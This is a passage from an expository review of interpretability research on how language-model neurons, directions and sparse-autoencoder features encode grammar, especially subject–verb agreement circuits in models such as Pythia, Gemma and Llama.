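- With novels, the examples mostly involved someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of sentences, without knowing which sets were a unit's top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the units' sets and 14% of the random sets. But a unit's pattern usually changed with the source of the text. Across four text collections, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

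This isn't straightforward evidence that BERT's units are polysemantic, because random directions produced patterns just as often, in 82% of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the top ten in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences differ between collections. A pattern among the top sentences can therefore reflect the collection more than the unit.

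A selectivity score is less exposed to this illusion because it uses all the sentence pairs, not just the ten strongest examples. But BLiMP is also a single, narrow collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For grammar, these would include ordinary text and other minimal pairs.

### Giving a neuron several descriptions

If a neuron has several meanings, one description will fit it badly. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write several descriptions. It collects the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, generates a broad description, breaks it into single conditions and groups similar conditions. It then revises each group's description up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations on other text.

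The method found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. The final average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so the descriptions still leave out much of what the neurons do.

The counts probably overstate how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. For one Llama neuron, the three meanings were the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world, which are narrower and broader versions of the same idea. The method can also lose a meaning. The first draft for another neuron mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but the six final descriptions cover only symbols, comments and faulty or unfinished code.

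Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each selected layer, and only texts that activate them strongly. Their method can therefore miss the weaker responses, which were the most mixed in the toy model, and the negative responses of neurons like those in the agreement circuit. They mainly compared the method with and without revision, which provides little evidence about whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one good description.

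### Splitting a unit into parts

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides the unit itself into subunits. The method takes the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to that activation. Inputs with similar contributions form a group, and each group gets its own subunit. If one of the original unit's weights matters mainly to one group, the method assigns it to that group's subunit. It divides the rest equally among the subunits.

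Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1. One group of inputs depends on the first weight, another depends on the second, and both use the third. The unit can be split into two subunits with weights of (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5). If the incoming activations are 1, 0 and 2, the original unit's weighted sum is 4, and the subunits' sums are 3 and 1. The subunits' sums always add up to the original sum, so the split doesn't change the model's output. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, usually reconstruct activations with some error.

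Any division of the weights would add up exactly, so the exact sum doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. Better evidence comes from a control in an image model, where randomly divided weights gave much less coherent subunits.

The results for language are mixed. Bağcı and colleagues tested two small models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. In one Gemma layer, descriptions of the subunits predicted activation strength better than descriptions from any other method tested, but some sparse autoencoders did better on three other measures. The rankings changed in another layer and in Qwen. In one example, the method divided a Gemma unit that responded to both website styling and conversational prose into 24 subunits. Subunits of this unit and two other units responded to narrower topics such as music releases, cell biology and sports scores.

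In these language models, the method split coordinates of the feedforward layer's output, not feedforward neurons. It can divide a feedforward neuron's weighted sum, but after the nonlinear function, the parts no longer add up to the neuron's output. If the parts are 3 and −2, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but the neuron's output is 1.

Neither *NeuronScope* nor *DUNE* includes a test of grammar. Researchers could split a unit that scores highly on agreement, then score each subunit on minimal pairs and on ordinary text. If one subunit kept the response to agreement and lost most of the unit's other responses, the original unit would be a mixture that the method can separate.

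### Do mixed neurons make sense once their effects are known?

Some neurons may look mixed only because researchers describe their inputs and ignore their outputs. A negative activation reverses what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Two unrelated inputs could be part of one function if the neuron's effect is appropriate for both.

The Llama neuron that responds to "it" and Russian nouns could work this way. Suppose its output vector makes English singular verbs such as "has" more probable. A positive activation after "it" would then promote "has", and a negative activation after a Russian noun would suppress "has", which makes sense because the next word will probably be Russian. The neuron that responds to "Chen and Sandino" and foreign plurals could do the same for English plural verbs.

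The "it" neuron is in the second-to-last layer and has a large estimated effect on the verb, which supports this reading. But Arora and colleagues estimated that effect from English sentences, so the estimate doesn't show what the neuron's negative activations do in Russian text.

The same explanation can't work for every neuron. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 pushes the next layer towards both "plural subject" and "formula". When only a formula is present, the constant −1 cancels the unwanted push towards "plural subject". Reading the output weights would confirm that the neuron is mixed. The Llama neuron for chemical production and French verbs may be mixed in the same way, unless its descriptions are wrong.

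Researchers can also easily invent a common purpose for two inputs after seeing them. A fairer test would use the neuron's output vector to predict which texts should activate it positively and which negatively, then check those predictions on new text. For the "it" neuron, researchers could also run Russian sentences through the model, set the neuron to its usual value for "it", and see whether English singular verbs become more probable.

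## Can a grammatical function be spread over many neurons?

A grammatical function can be spread over many neurons in at least three ways. Many neurons may each carry a weak signal that becomes reliable only when combined. The information may lie along a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) that matches no single neuron. Or several neurons may carry copies of the same information. Selectivity scores tend to miss the first two cases. They find copies, but ablating the copies one at a time makes each look unimportant.

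### Weak signals that add up

Suppose a neuron's activations average 0.3 higher on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The best rule is to call a sentence grammatical if its activation is above the midpoint between the two averages. If the activations in each group are normally distributed, this rule is right for 56% of sentences. The correlation between the activations and the labels is only 0.15.

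If we add up the activations of 100 such neurons whose random variation is independent, the difference between the averages grows to 100 × 0.3 = 30, but the standard deviation grows only to √100 = 10, because independent variations partly cancel. The averages are now 3 standard deviations apart, and the midpoint rule is right for 93% of sentences.

| Neurons | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Sentences classified correctly |
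|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% |
| 100 | 3 | 93% |
| 400 | 6 | 99.9% |

For independent neurons, the squared distances add up: 100 × 0.3² = 9, which is 3².

With 1,000 minimal pairs, each of the 100 neurons would have a Welch t of about 6.7, far more than chance produces, but a search could still miss them all. A localiser that keeps the top 1% of units would drop them if enough other units responded more strongly, and a z-score threshold would drop them if they responded just as weakly to many other phenomena. Ablation would miss them too, because removing one neuron lowers the accuracy of the sum by only 0.1 percentage points, and removing 50 still leaves it at 86%.

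The calculation depends heavily on the neurons varying independently. If the random variations of every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because all the neurons also respond to sentence length, the sum of 100 neurons would be right for only 68% of sentences, no better than the sum of 10 independent ones. Adding more neurons would hardly help.

### A direction that matches no unit

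Shared variation does less harm if it affects units in opposite ways, because a suitable combination can cancel it. Suppose two units respond weakly to grammaticality and strongly to whether a sentence is a question:

unit 1 = g + 5q

unit 2 = g − 5q

Here g is 1 for a grammatical sentence and −1 for an ungrammatical one, and q is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement.

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
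|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical question | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Grammatical statement | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Ungrammatical question | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Ungrammatical statement | −6 | 4 | −2 |

Each unit mainly distinguishes questions from statements, but the sum of their responses separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences perfectly. If the sentences in each pair were both questions or both statements, a score based on the difference in response within pairs would still find both units. Welch's test ignores the pairing, so it would rank them much lower. Superposition makes such misalignment between single neurons and grammatical functions unavoidable.

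Li and Kim, in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for a direction of this kind in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the final layer's activations at the last token and subtracted the average for that token, so that the classification could not depend on whether a sentence ended in a question mark or a full stop. They then averaged the results for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and used the difference between the two averages as the direction's weights. To classify a new sentence, they multiplied each activation by its weight, added up the products, and called the sentence grammatical if the total was positive. In the example above, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the weights are (2, 2) and the method classifies all four sentences correctly.

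In the first experiment, the directions came from sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, which contain many kinds of error. Li and Kim tested the directions on BLiMP and counted a set as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was at least 5 percentage points. The share of successful sets ranged from 13.4% in the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

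They then tested whether a direction found with one phenomenon works for others. They calculated a direction for each of 40 BLiMP sets and applied it to all 40. In Llama 3.1 8B, 94.4% of these combinations succeeded at the last token, so nearly all the tests across phenomena must have succeeded. In the smallest Pythia model, only 7.8% of the combinations did. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so part of the response is specific to the rule.

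A second experiment gives more direct evidence of a shared direction. Li and Kim removed from each direction the part it shared with the average of 26 directions for other grammatical sets. The remainder no longer distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Removing the part shared with directions for properties such as plausibility and truth made almost no difference. The direction does not simply follow probability either. When Li and Kim calculated the direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

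The shared direction is still a fairly weak signal. In five of the strongest models, accuracy on English averaged 66.6%. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the average totals for the two groups of sentences are only about 0.86 standard deviations apart.

The method may understate what the activations contain, because a difference between averages doesn't account for how units vary together. If unit 2 in the example were 5q, its average would be the same for both groups and it would get a weight of zero, even though subtracting it from unit 1 would leave g. A trained classifier can find such combinations.

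Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies damaged by randomly inserting, deleting or shuffling words. In six models, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in 80% to 88% of BLiMP pairs, while the models' own probabilities did so in 75% to 80%. Comparing two sentences is easier than classifying one, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 66.6%.

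The classifier's training sentences did not target any particular rule, yet it classified 88% to 97% of subject–verb agreement pairs correctly. For ellipsis, its accuracy was only 71% to 78%, compared with 82% to 89% using probabilities. A general direction for grammaticality therefore seems to exist, but it works better for some rules than for others.

### Number features from sparse autoencoders

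To choose a verb, a model needs to represent the subject's number, and a direction for grammaticality does not provide that. Researchers often look for more specific directions with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector using a few learned directions. A common version computes

z = TopK(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

where h is the original vector and ĥ its reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants a and c to make ĥ as close to h as possible. There are usually many more features than coordinates, but only a few can be active at once. The hope is that each feature will then correspond to one property.

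In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used such features to study verb choice in Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired sentence beginnings such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and copied one feature's strength at the noun from one beginning to the other. Using 367 verb pairs such as "is" and "are", they then measured how far this moved the model's preference between singular and plural verbs towards the preference it showed after the beginning they had copied from.

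The table shows the results for the strongest feature in each model's initial token vectors. The first percentage is the effect of giving a plural noun the singular value, and the second is the effect of giving a singular noun the plural value. An effect of 100% is a complete shift in preference.

| Type of beginning | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The **dogs** in the park | 63%, 26% | 47%, 25% | 33%, 67% |
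| The **dogs** that the woman sees | 64%, 21% | 56%, 26% | 46%, 69% |
| The woman that the **dogs** | 74%, 19% | 110%, 37% | 88%, 96% |

So one learned direction can control much of a model's choice of verb. The two larger models each had one dominant number feature, while Pythia-70M had eight with a sizeable effect. One of the eight was strongest for words for groups of people, such as "teachers" and "voters", and another for words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks".

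Almost all the number features were active on plural nouns and inactive on singular ones. The exceptions were one singular feature in Llama and some in Pythia that appeared only with longer sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, much as English adds "-s" to "dog". This explanation fits the results in Pythia and Gemma, where removing the plural feature had a larger effect than adding it, but in Llama adding it had the larger effect.

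The autoencoder could also cause the lack of singular features. Suppose a model represents number symmetrically, with −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones. An autoencoder could include the −1 in a feature that is active on every noun, then add a plural feature worth 2. This reconstructs both values exactly and needs one fewer active feature for singular nouns than separate singular and plural features would, so training could favor it when the number of active features is limited. The plural would then look marked even though the model represents singular and plural symmetrically.

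### Errors in the learned features

Solinsky and Pakhomov report other problems with learned features. Their autoencoders for Pythia generally reproduced 80% to 90% of the variation in the activations, so the missing part could contain grammatical information. Autoencoders for an untrained copy of Pythia did about as well, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful.

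The learned features failed most clearly in the vectors that determine how much information attention moves between two positions. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied an attention head that helps carry grammatical number from the subject to the end of an unfinished sentence. They removed each of 1,024 learned features in turn from one of the head's vectors. This weakened the transfer of number by more than half for 11.0% of the features, no better than the 11.6% for random directions.

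Two plural features in Pythia's first feedforward layer also had almost the same effects on later layers, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the autoencoder split one feature in two. Raising the value of another feature strongly promoted plural verbs, but normally that feature did not track whether the subject was singular or plural in the sentences they studied. A feature can therefore change the verb even if the model does not ordinarily use that feature to choose it.

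Arora and colleagues raise similar objections to autoencoders and add another, absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a plural feature might be inactive on "children" because a feature for that word already encodes that it is plural. They also question whether autoencoders are necessary. With a better method for estimating contributions, circuits of feedforward neurons for subject–verb agreement were about as small as circuits of learned features. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at different token positions separately, were nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms.

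The plural features in the table changed verb choice substantially and consistently, which is good evidence, despite these errors, that their directions encode grammatical number. It is much less certain how many number features a model has, or whether it has one for the singular, because both depend on how the autoencoder divides the activations.

### Redundant copies

Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the next layer predicts a plural verb if their sum is above 0.5. Each neuron has a perfect selectivity score, but setting any one or two of them to zero doesn't change the prediction, because the sum for a plural subject is still at least 1. The model stops predicting plural verbs only when all three are set to zero.

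*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a language model with 125 million parameters. One unit in the first layer helped distinguish function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words, such as "Nintendo". Removing its output changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, which corresponds to a change of about 0.1% in the probability of the correct token.

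Oskin then removed the whole direction that separates the two kinds of word. For a vector x and a direction u of length one, this means replacing x with

x − (x·u)u

which subtracts everything that any unit has contributed along u. Doing this to the first feedforward layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so ablating single units understates its importance.

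The ratios probably exaggerate the contrast. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so a random direction usually contains very little of the variation between tokens, and removing it does little harm. A direction along which common words differ strongly contains much more of that variation. A fairer control would be an unrelated direction with the same amount of variation.

The model's feedforward layers are also unusual because a quarter of each layer's budget goes to units that multiply two values between 0 and 1. Some compute A × B, which is high if both properties are present, and others compute A × (1 − B), which is high if A is present and B is not. Standard models don't have these units and may have more or less redundancy. The distinction between function words and content words is useful for grammar, but it is not a grammatical rule like agreement.

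Removing these special units from several layers at once gives further evidence of redundancy. The increases in loss from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats, but removing them from all layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, as one would expect if layers can partly replace one another. But most of the damage was not specific to these units, since removing an equal number of random ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

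If removing one unit has a negligible effect, the others may be copies of it or may carry weak signals of their own. Removing more and more units would help to tell these cases apart. Accuracy falls gradually from the start if there are 100 weak signals, but stays the same until the last unit is gone if the units are exact copies, like the three plural neurons.

### Concentrated, but not in one neuron

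Some units may still carry more grammatical information than others. Sato, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *言語モデルの内部表現における文法情報の局所性について* ("On the locality of grammatical information in the internal representations of language models"), measured how unevenly this information is distributed in Llama 3 8B. They added an end-of-text token to each BLiMP sentence and recorded the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates at that token in every layer. They ranked these units by the absolute value of Welch's t and trained a linear classifier on only the top 40, or 1%.

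The 40 units were enough to classify nearly 85% of sentences correctly. Matching their accuracy with units chosen at random from the rest took about 240 or more in layers up to the 15th, about 240 from there to layer 25, and 120 to 240 in the last layers. A second method, which penalised the classifier for each unit it used, favoured similar units. It also needed more units in later layers, so the information seems to become more spread out towards the end of the model.

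Grammatical information is spread widely through the layer, although Sato and colleagues conclude from the same figures that it is localised. If 240 random units match the top 40, the other 4,056 units can form 16 separate groups of 240 that each do about as well. Removing the top 40 would therefore leave plenty of grammatical information in the layer.

The pooling calculation shows roughly how strong individual units need to be. An accuracy of 85% requires the averages to be 2.07 standard deviations apart. If the units were independent and equally good, each of the top 40 would need a distance of 0.33, and each of the 240 others a distance of 0.13. On its own, a top unit would classify about 57% of sentences correctly, and one of the others about 53%. Real units are not independent, and some of the 40 must be better than others, but the group could reach 85% even if no single unit came close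 to that accuracy.

A ratio of six could also arise without dedicated grammar units. Suppose grammaticality shifted the activations along a randomly chosen direction. The coordinates' weights in that direction would follow a normal distribution, so some would be larger than others by chance. The largest 1% would have about nine times the average squared weight of the rest. If the units' random variation were independent and equal in size, the top 40 would match about 370 random others. Repeating the experiment after randomly rotating the activations would show whether the effect is more concentrated in the original coordinates than in random ones.

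Wang and colleagues also found that grammatical information was partly concentrated and partly spread out. They searched the residual-stream coordinates of all layers together and forced their classifier to use very few. With only 0.01% of the coordinates, or about ten, it still worked well on BLiMP. Random sets of the same size did worse but also carried some signal, and the gap widened as the sets got smaller.

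A small group of neurons can hold all the information about a grammatical function without any single neuron holding all of it. Suppose 40 of 4,096 units each have a distance of 0.33 and the rest do not respond to grammar. Those 40 units, about 1% of the total, then hold all the information, but removing any one of them lowers the group's accuracy only from 85% to 84.7%. Real circuits can be smaller. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B that has 18 feedforward neurons and one attention head.

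## How few neurons can carry a grammatical function?

In several models, fewer than 60 feedforward neurons account for at least half of the preference for the correct verb form. This is the best evidence so far that individual neurons can explain a grammatical ability. It comes from tracing which neurons affect the choice of verb form, not from scoring how neurons respond to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Nearly all of it concerns subject–verb agreement.

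### Two number units in an older network

The first clear example came from an LSTM, a type of network that was common before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time, and each unit has a memory that it updates at every word:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new value

The network computes f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current word and its own previous state. They let a unit store whether the subject is singular or plural. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", a unit with f = 0 and i = 1 at "boy" would replace its old memory with a value for "singular". With f = 1 and i = 0 at "near the cars", it would keep that value until the verb.

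Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found two units that work roughly like this. Their network had 1,300 units in two layers and had learned from Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still preferred the correct verb:

- Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy" from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing. It had little effect if the subject was singular.
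- Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy on sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy" from 87.2% to 54.2%. It had little effect if the subject was plural.

On a mixed collection of sentences from real texts, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit made little difference. Anyone who tested only those sentences could have missed the singular unit.

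Neither unit mattered much when the verb directly followed the subject or came after one or two adverbs. To see where else the network stored number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on all the units except these two. It could identify the subject's number for a few words after the subject, but at "cars" its predictions became consistently wrong because the other units now encoded the number of the latest noun. The network thus encoded number in very few units for agreement over long distances and across more units for agreement over short distances.

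A third unit, number 1150, followed sentence structure. Its activity tracked the stretch between the main subject and its verb, and it was strongly connected to the two number units. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the reason to look for such units is that the number units need some signal that controls when they store and release a number.

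### From thousands of units to a single neuron

Early results for transformers were much less clear-cut. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) used activation patching in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The doctor near the cars", replaced one unit's activation with its value for "The doctors near the cars", and measured the change in the ratio between the probabilities of the plural and singular verbs. They then replaced increasing numbers of units at once, starting with those that had the largest effects.

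For simple English sentences, the researchers had to replace 17.5% of the units in the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (about 4,500 of 25,600) to match the effect of replacing all of them. The share was 4.5% for the multilingual model XGLM and only 1.0% for BERT, the smallest share they tested. The total for GPT-2 is 25 × 1,024, so these units are coordinates of the residual stream, which tend to describe a computation less compactly than feedforward neurons do.

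In XGLM, the effect of replacing units peaked at 16.5% of the units and then declined, because many of the remaining units slightly favored the wrong verb. But when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, almost every additional group of units increased the effect, so the information seemed to be spread through most of the model.

The units with the largest effects seemed to be specific to agreement. Mueller and colleagues compared the top 30 units for each type of sentence with the top 30 for predicting common word pairs and for matching nouns with plausible adjectives. The agreement units overlapped considerably across sentence types, but hardly at all with the units for the other two tasks.

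Single feedforward neurons can have much larger effects. In GPT-2 large, neuron 892 in layer 31 promotes the word "an". When researchers gave the model a text about picking fruit from an apple tree, "an" was the most probable next word. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made "a" more probable. Restoring only this neuron's activation from the apple text undid 50% of the change in the model's output, as much as restoring the whole feedforward layer. The neuron's output vector closely matches the model's vector for "an", which explains how it raises that word's score. But the 50% comes from one text, and the neuron does only the last step, after other parts of the model have predicted that "apple" is coming.

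*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traced more of the steps for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B. At the last word before the verb, one attention head in layer 13 adds a vector that points in opposite directions for singular and plural subjects. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's feedforward part then responds to this vector. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which promotes "is", "was" and "has".

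One gated neuron can therefore represent both numbers, whereas the LSTM used a separate unit for each. The same head and neuron are important in Spanish. When the researchers added the direction found with English sentences to the head's output, the model switched from singular to plural verbs in Spanish, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They also found a head with the same role in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

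Even neuron 2069 does not separate singular from plural perfectly. Its negative activations also promote a few plural verbs in other languages, such as Italian "sembrano" ("they seem"). The study covered only Gemma models and two fairly similar languages, so other models may use a different mechanism.

### How relevance patching works

Activation patching measures a neuron's effect directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for every neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feedforward neurons at each token position. Relevance patching estimates the effects of all of them together:

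1. Run the model on a beginning such as "The secretaries near the cars". Record every activation and the difference between the scores for "have" and "has".
2. Make a locally linear copy of the model by replacing each nonlinear step with multiplication by a fixed number. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The copy keeps σ(x) at the value it had for this sentence. It also keeps the attention weights and the divisors in the normalization steps fixed.
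3. Calculate the gradient for each neuron, meaning how much the difference between "have" and "has" would change in the copy if the neuron's activation rose by one.
4. Multiply the gradient by the neuron's activation. If there is a matching sentence with a singular subject, multiply it by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences instead.

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 and is the only input to a later neuron B, with a weight of 1.5. B's input is then 3, and SiLU multiplies it by 0.953 to give 2.86. If each unit of B's activation adds 0.5 to the preference for "have", B adds 1.43. In the linear copy, A's gradient is 1.5 × 0.953 × 0.5 = 0.714. Multiplying this by A's activation of 2 gives 1.43, which is exactly how much the preference for "have" would fall if A's activation were zero.

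The ordinary gradient would give 1.63, because SiLU's slope at an input of 3 is greater than 0.953. The error can be much larger at other inputs. SiLU reaches its minimum at an input of about −1.28, where its slope is zero, so the ordinary gradient would give A no credit even though B has an activation of −0.28 and still affects the verb.

In a real model, a neuron affects many others at once and also changes the attention weights, so relevance patching gives only an estimate. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested its accuracy on sentences in which the model has to work out who receives an object. For the outputs of GPT-2 large's feedforward layers, the estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention, and the test compared whole layers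 at each position, not single neurons. Researchers therefore still need to change the activations of the neurons they select and measure the effect.

### Agreement circuits in Llama

Arora and colleagues developed relevance patching at the same time and used it to rank single feedforward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They judged a circuit for subject–verb agreement by two measures:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − baseline) / (normal preference − baseline)

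completeness = (preference without the circuit − baseline) / (normal preference − baseline)

The preference is the score for the correct verb minus the score for the incorrect one. The baseline is the preference when all neurons are set to their average activations. "Only the circuit" means that every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation, and "without the circuit" means that only the circuit's neurons are. If the normal preference is 4, the baseline is 0, the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the other neurons give 0.4, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A completeness score close to zero is best, despite the name.

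A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of those at a single token position, scored nearly perfectly on both measures. It was as small as the circuits built from learned features.

Other results had suggested that it takes far more neurons than learned features to carry a grammatical function. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's preference, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues write that such comparisons used the outputs of feedforward layers instead of their activations, which probably explains much of the gap. The models also differ greatly in size.

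Even a circuit of 200 neurons is not a simple explanation, because the other neurons still supply their average values and attention still moves information between words. When the researchers also tried to identify how the neurons connect, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

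### How the agreement circuit changes during training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tracks subject-verb agreement during the training of Pythia-1B and ten copies of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The test sentences come in pairs with beginnings like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct verb above the incorrect one after both beginnings, so a model that always chooses the singular verb scores zero.

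At steps 256 and 512 of training, the models did almost exactly that. They had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, less than 2% of the way through training. At that step, the median accuracy of the smaller models was 96.9%, and Pythia-1B scored 99.0%. Their final scores were lower, at 91.7% and 94.8%.

To measure a circuit's effect, the researchers used the agreement gap G, which is the average difference in log probability between the verb that fits the original subject and the one that doesn't. They defined

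necessity = (G − G with average activations) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with swapped activations) / (G − G for the other sentence)

Necessity is 100% if replacing the circuit's activations with averages removes the preference entirely. To measure sufficiency, the researchers replace the circuit's activations with its activations from the sentence with the other subject number. Sufficiency is 100% if this changes the verb prediction as much as changing the subject would.

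At each stage of training, they used relevance patching to rank the neurons at the subject. They then estimated how many top-ranked neurons it took for both measures to reach 50%. The table shows five of the eleven models.

| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
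| Pythia-410M, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

All the models needed hundreds of neurons when they first learned agreement and far fewer later, but the counts for two of the smaller models, including seed 4, jumped when their training had sudden setbacks. Without those two, the final counts for Pythia-410M range from 6 to 58. The counts are approximate because the researchers tested only powers of two and estimated the values in between.

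In the other models, most neurons in the later sets had also mattered earlier. For example, 20 of Pythia-1B's 21 neurons at step 18,000 were also among its 41 at step 50,000. Training thus seems to concentrate the effect in part of the original group.

The attention heads also changed during training. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer, layer 15 counting from zero, carried most of the number information at step 2,000. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons that had sent information through the earlier heads now sent it through this one. The most important head also changed in six of the ten smaller models. The researchers could not explain why training reorganizes a circuit that already works. They guess that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then helps a more specialized one form.

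### Eighteen neurons and one head

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit they could find in the fully trained Pythia-1B. It has 18 of the model's 131,072 feedforward neurons and one attention head:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns.
- Head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb.
- Eight neurons at that last word, in layers 14 and 15, change the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

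The normal agreement gap is 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduces the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping in its activations from the sentence with the other subject number changes the gap to −2.29, which makes the incorrect verb about 10 times as probable as the correct one. A complete reversal would give −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

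The head accounts for most of this effect. Alone, it is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient, because much of the number information passes through it. The ten subject neurons alone probably control less than half of the preference, since reaching 50% took about 31 top-ranked neurons at the subject.

Even so, the other neurons in the same layers and positions add very little. When the researchers replaced all their activations with those from random sentences whose subject had the other number, the gap stayed at 3.54. This part of the model seems to contain few redundant copies of the number information.

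The ten subject neurons clearly detected plurals in a test on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 other words. One neuron in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on both singular nouns and other words. The neurons don't distinguish singular nouns from words that aren't nouns, which supports the idea that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. This result can't come from how an autoencoder divides up the activations, whereas the similar finding with sparse autoencoders could.

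At the last word before the verb, however, some neurons respond to singular subjects. One neuron in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have". Another is active after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has".

Five of the eight neurons at that position work against agreement by promoting the wrong verbs or suppressing the right ones. Replacing all five with their averages increases the agreement gap by 24.7%, to about 4.3. Mueller and colleagues found units with similar effects, and Gemma 2B has an attention head that favors the wrong verb. A unit can therefore respond consistently to a subject's number and still make the model worse at choosing the verb. These components may keep the model from becoming too confident, but nobody has shown this for agreement.

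The head carries number along a single direction. Its output before the final projection has 256 coordinates, and the researchers used training to find the one direction in them that best controls the verb. Swapping only the value along that direction was 71% sufficient, slightly more than swapping all 256 coordinates. Swapping everything except that direction had almost no effect. Methods that learn a direction can overfit to the words in the training sentences, so this test is worth repeating with new nouns. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar direction in Gemma without training one to change the verb, which makes overfitting a less likely explanation.

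### New sentences and a failure

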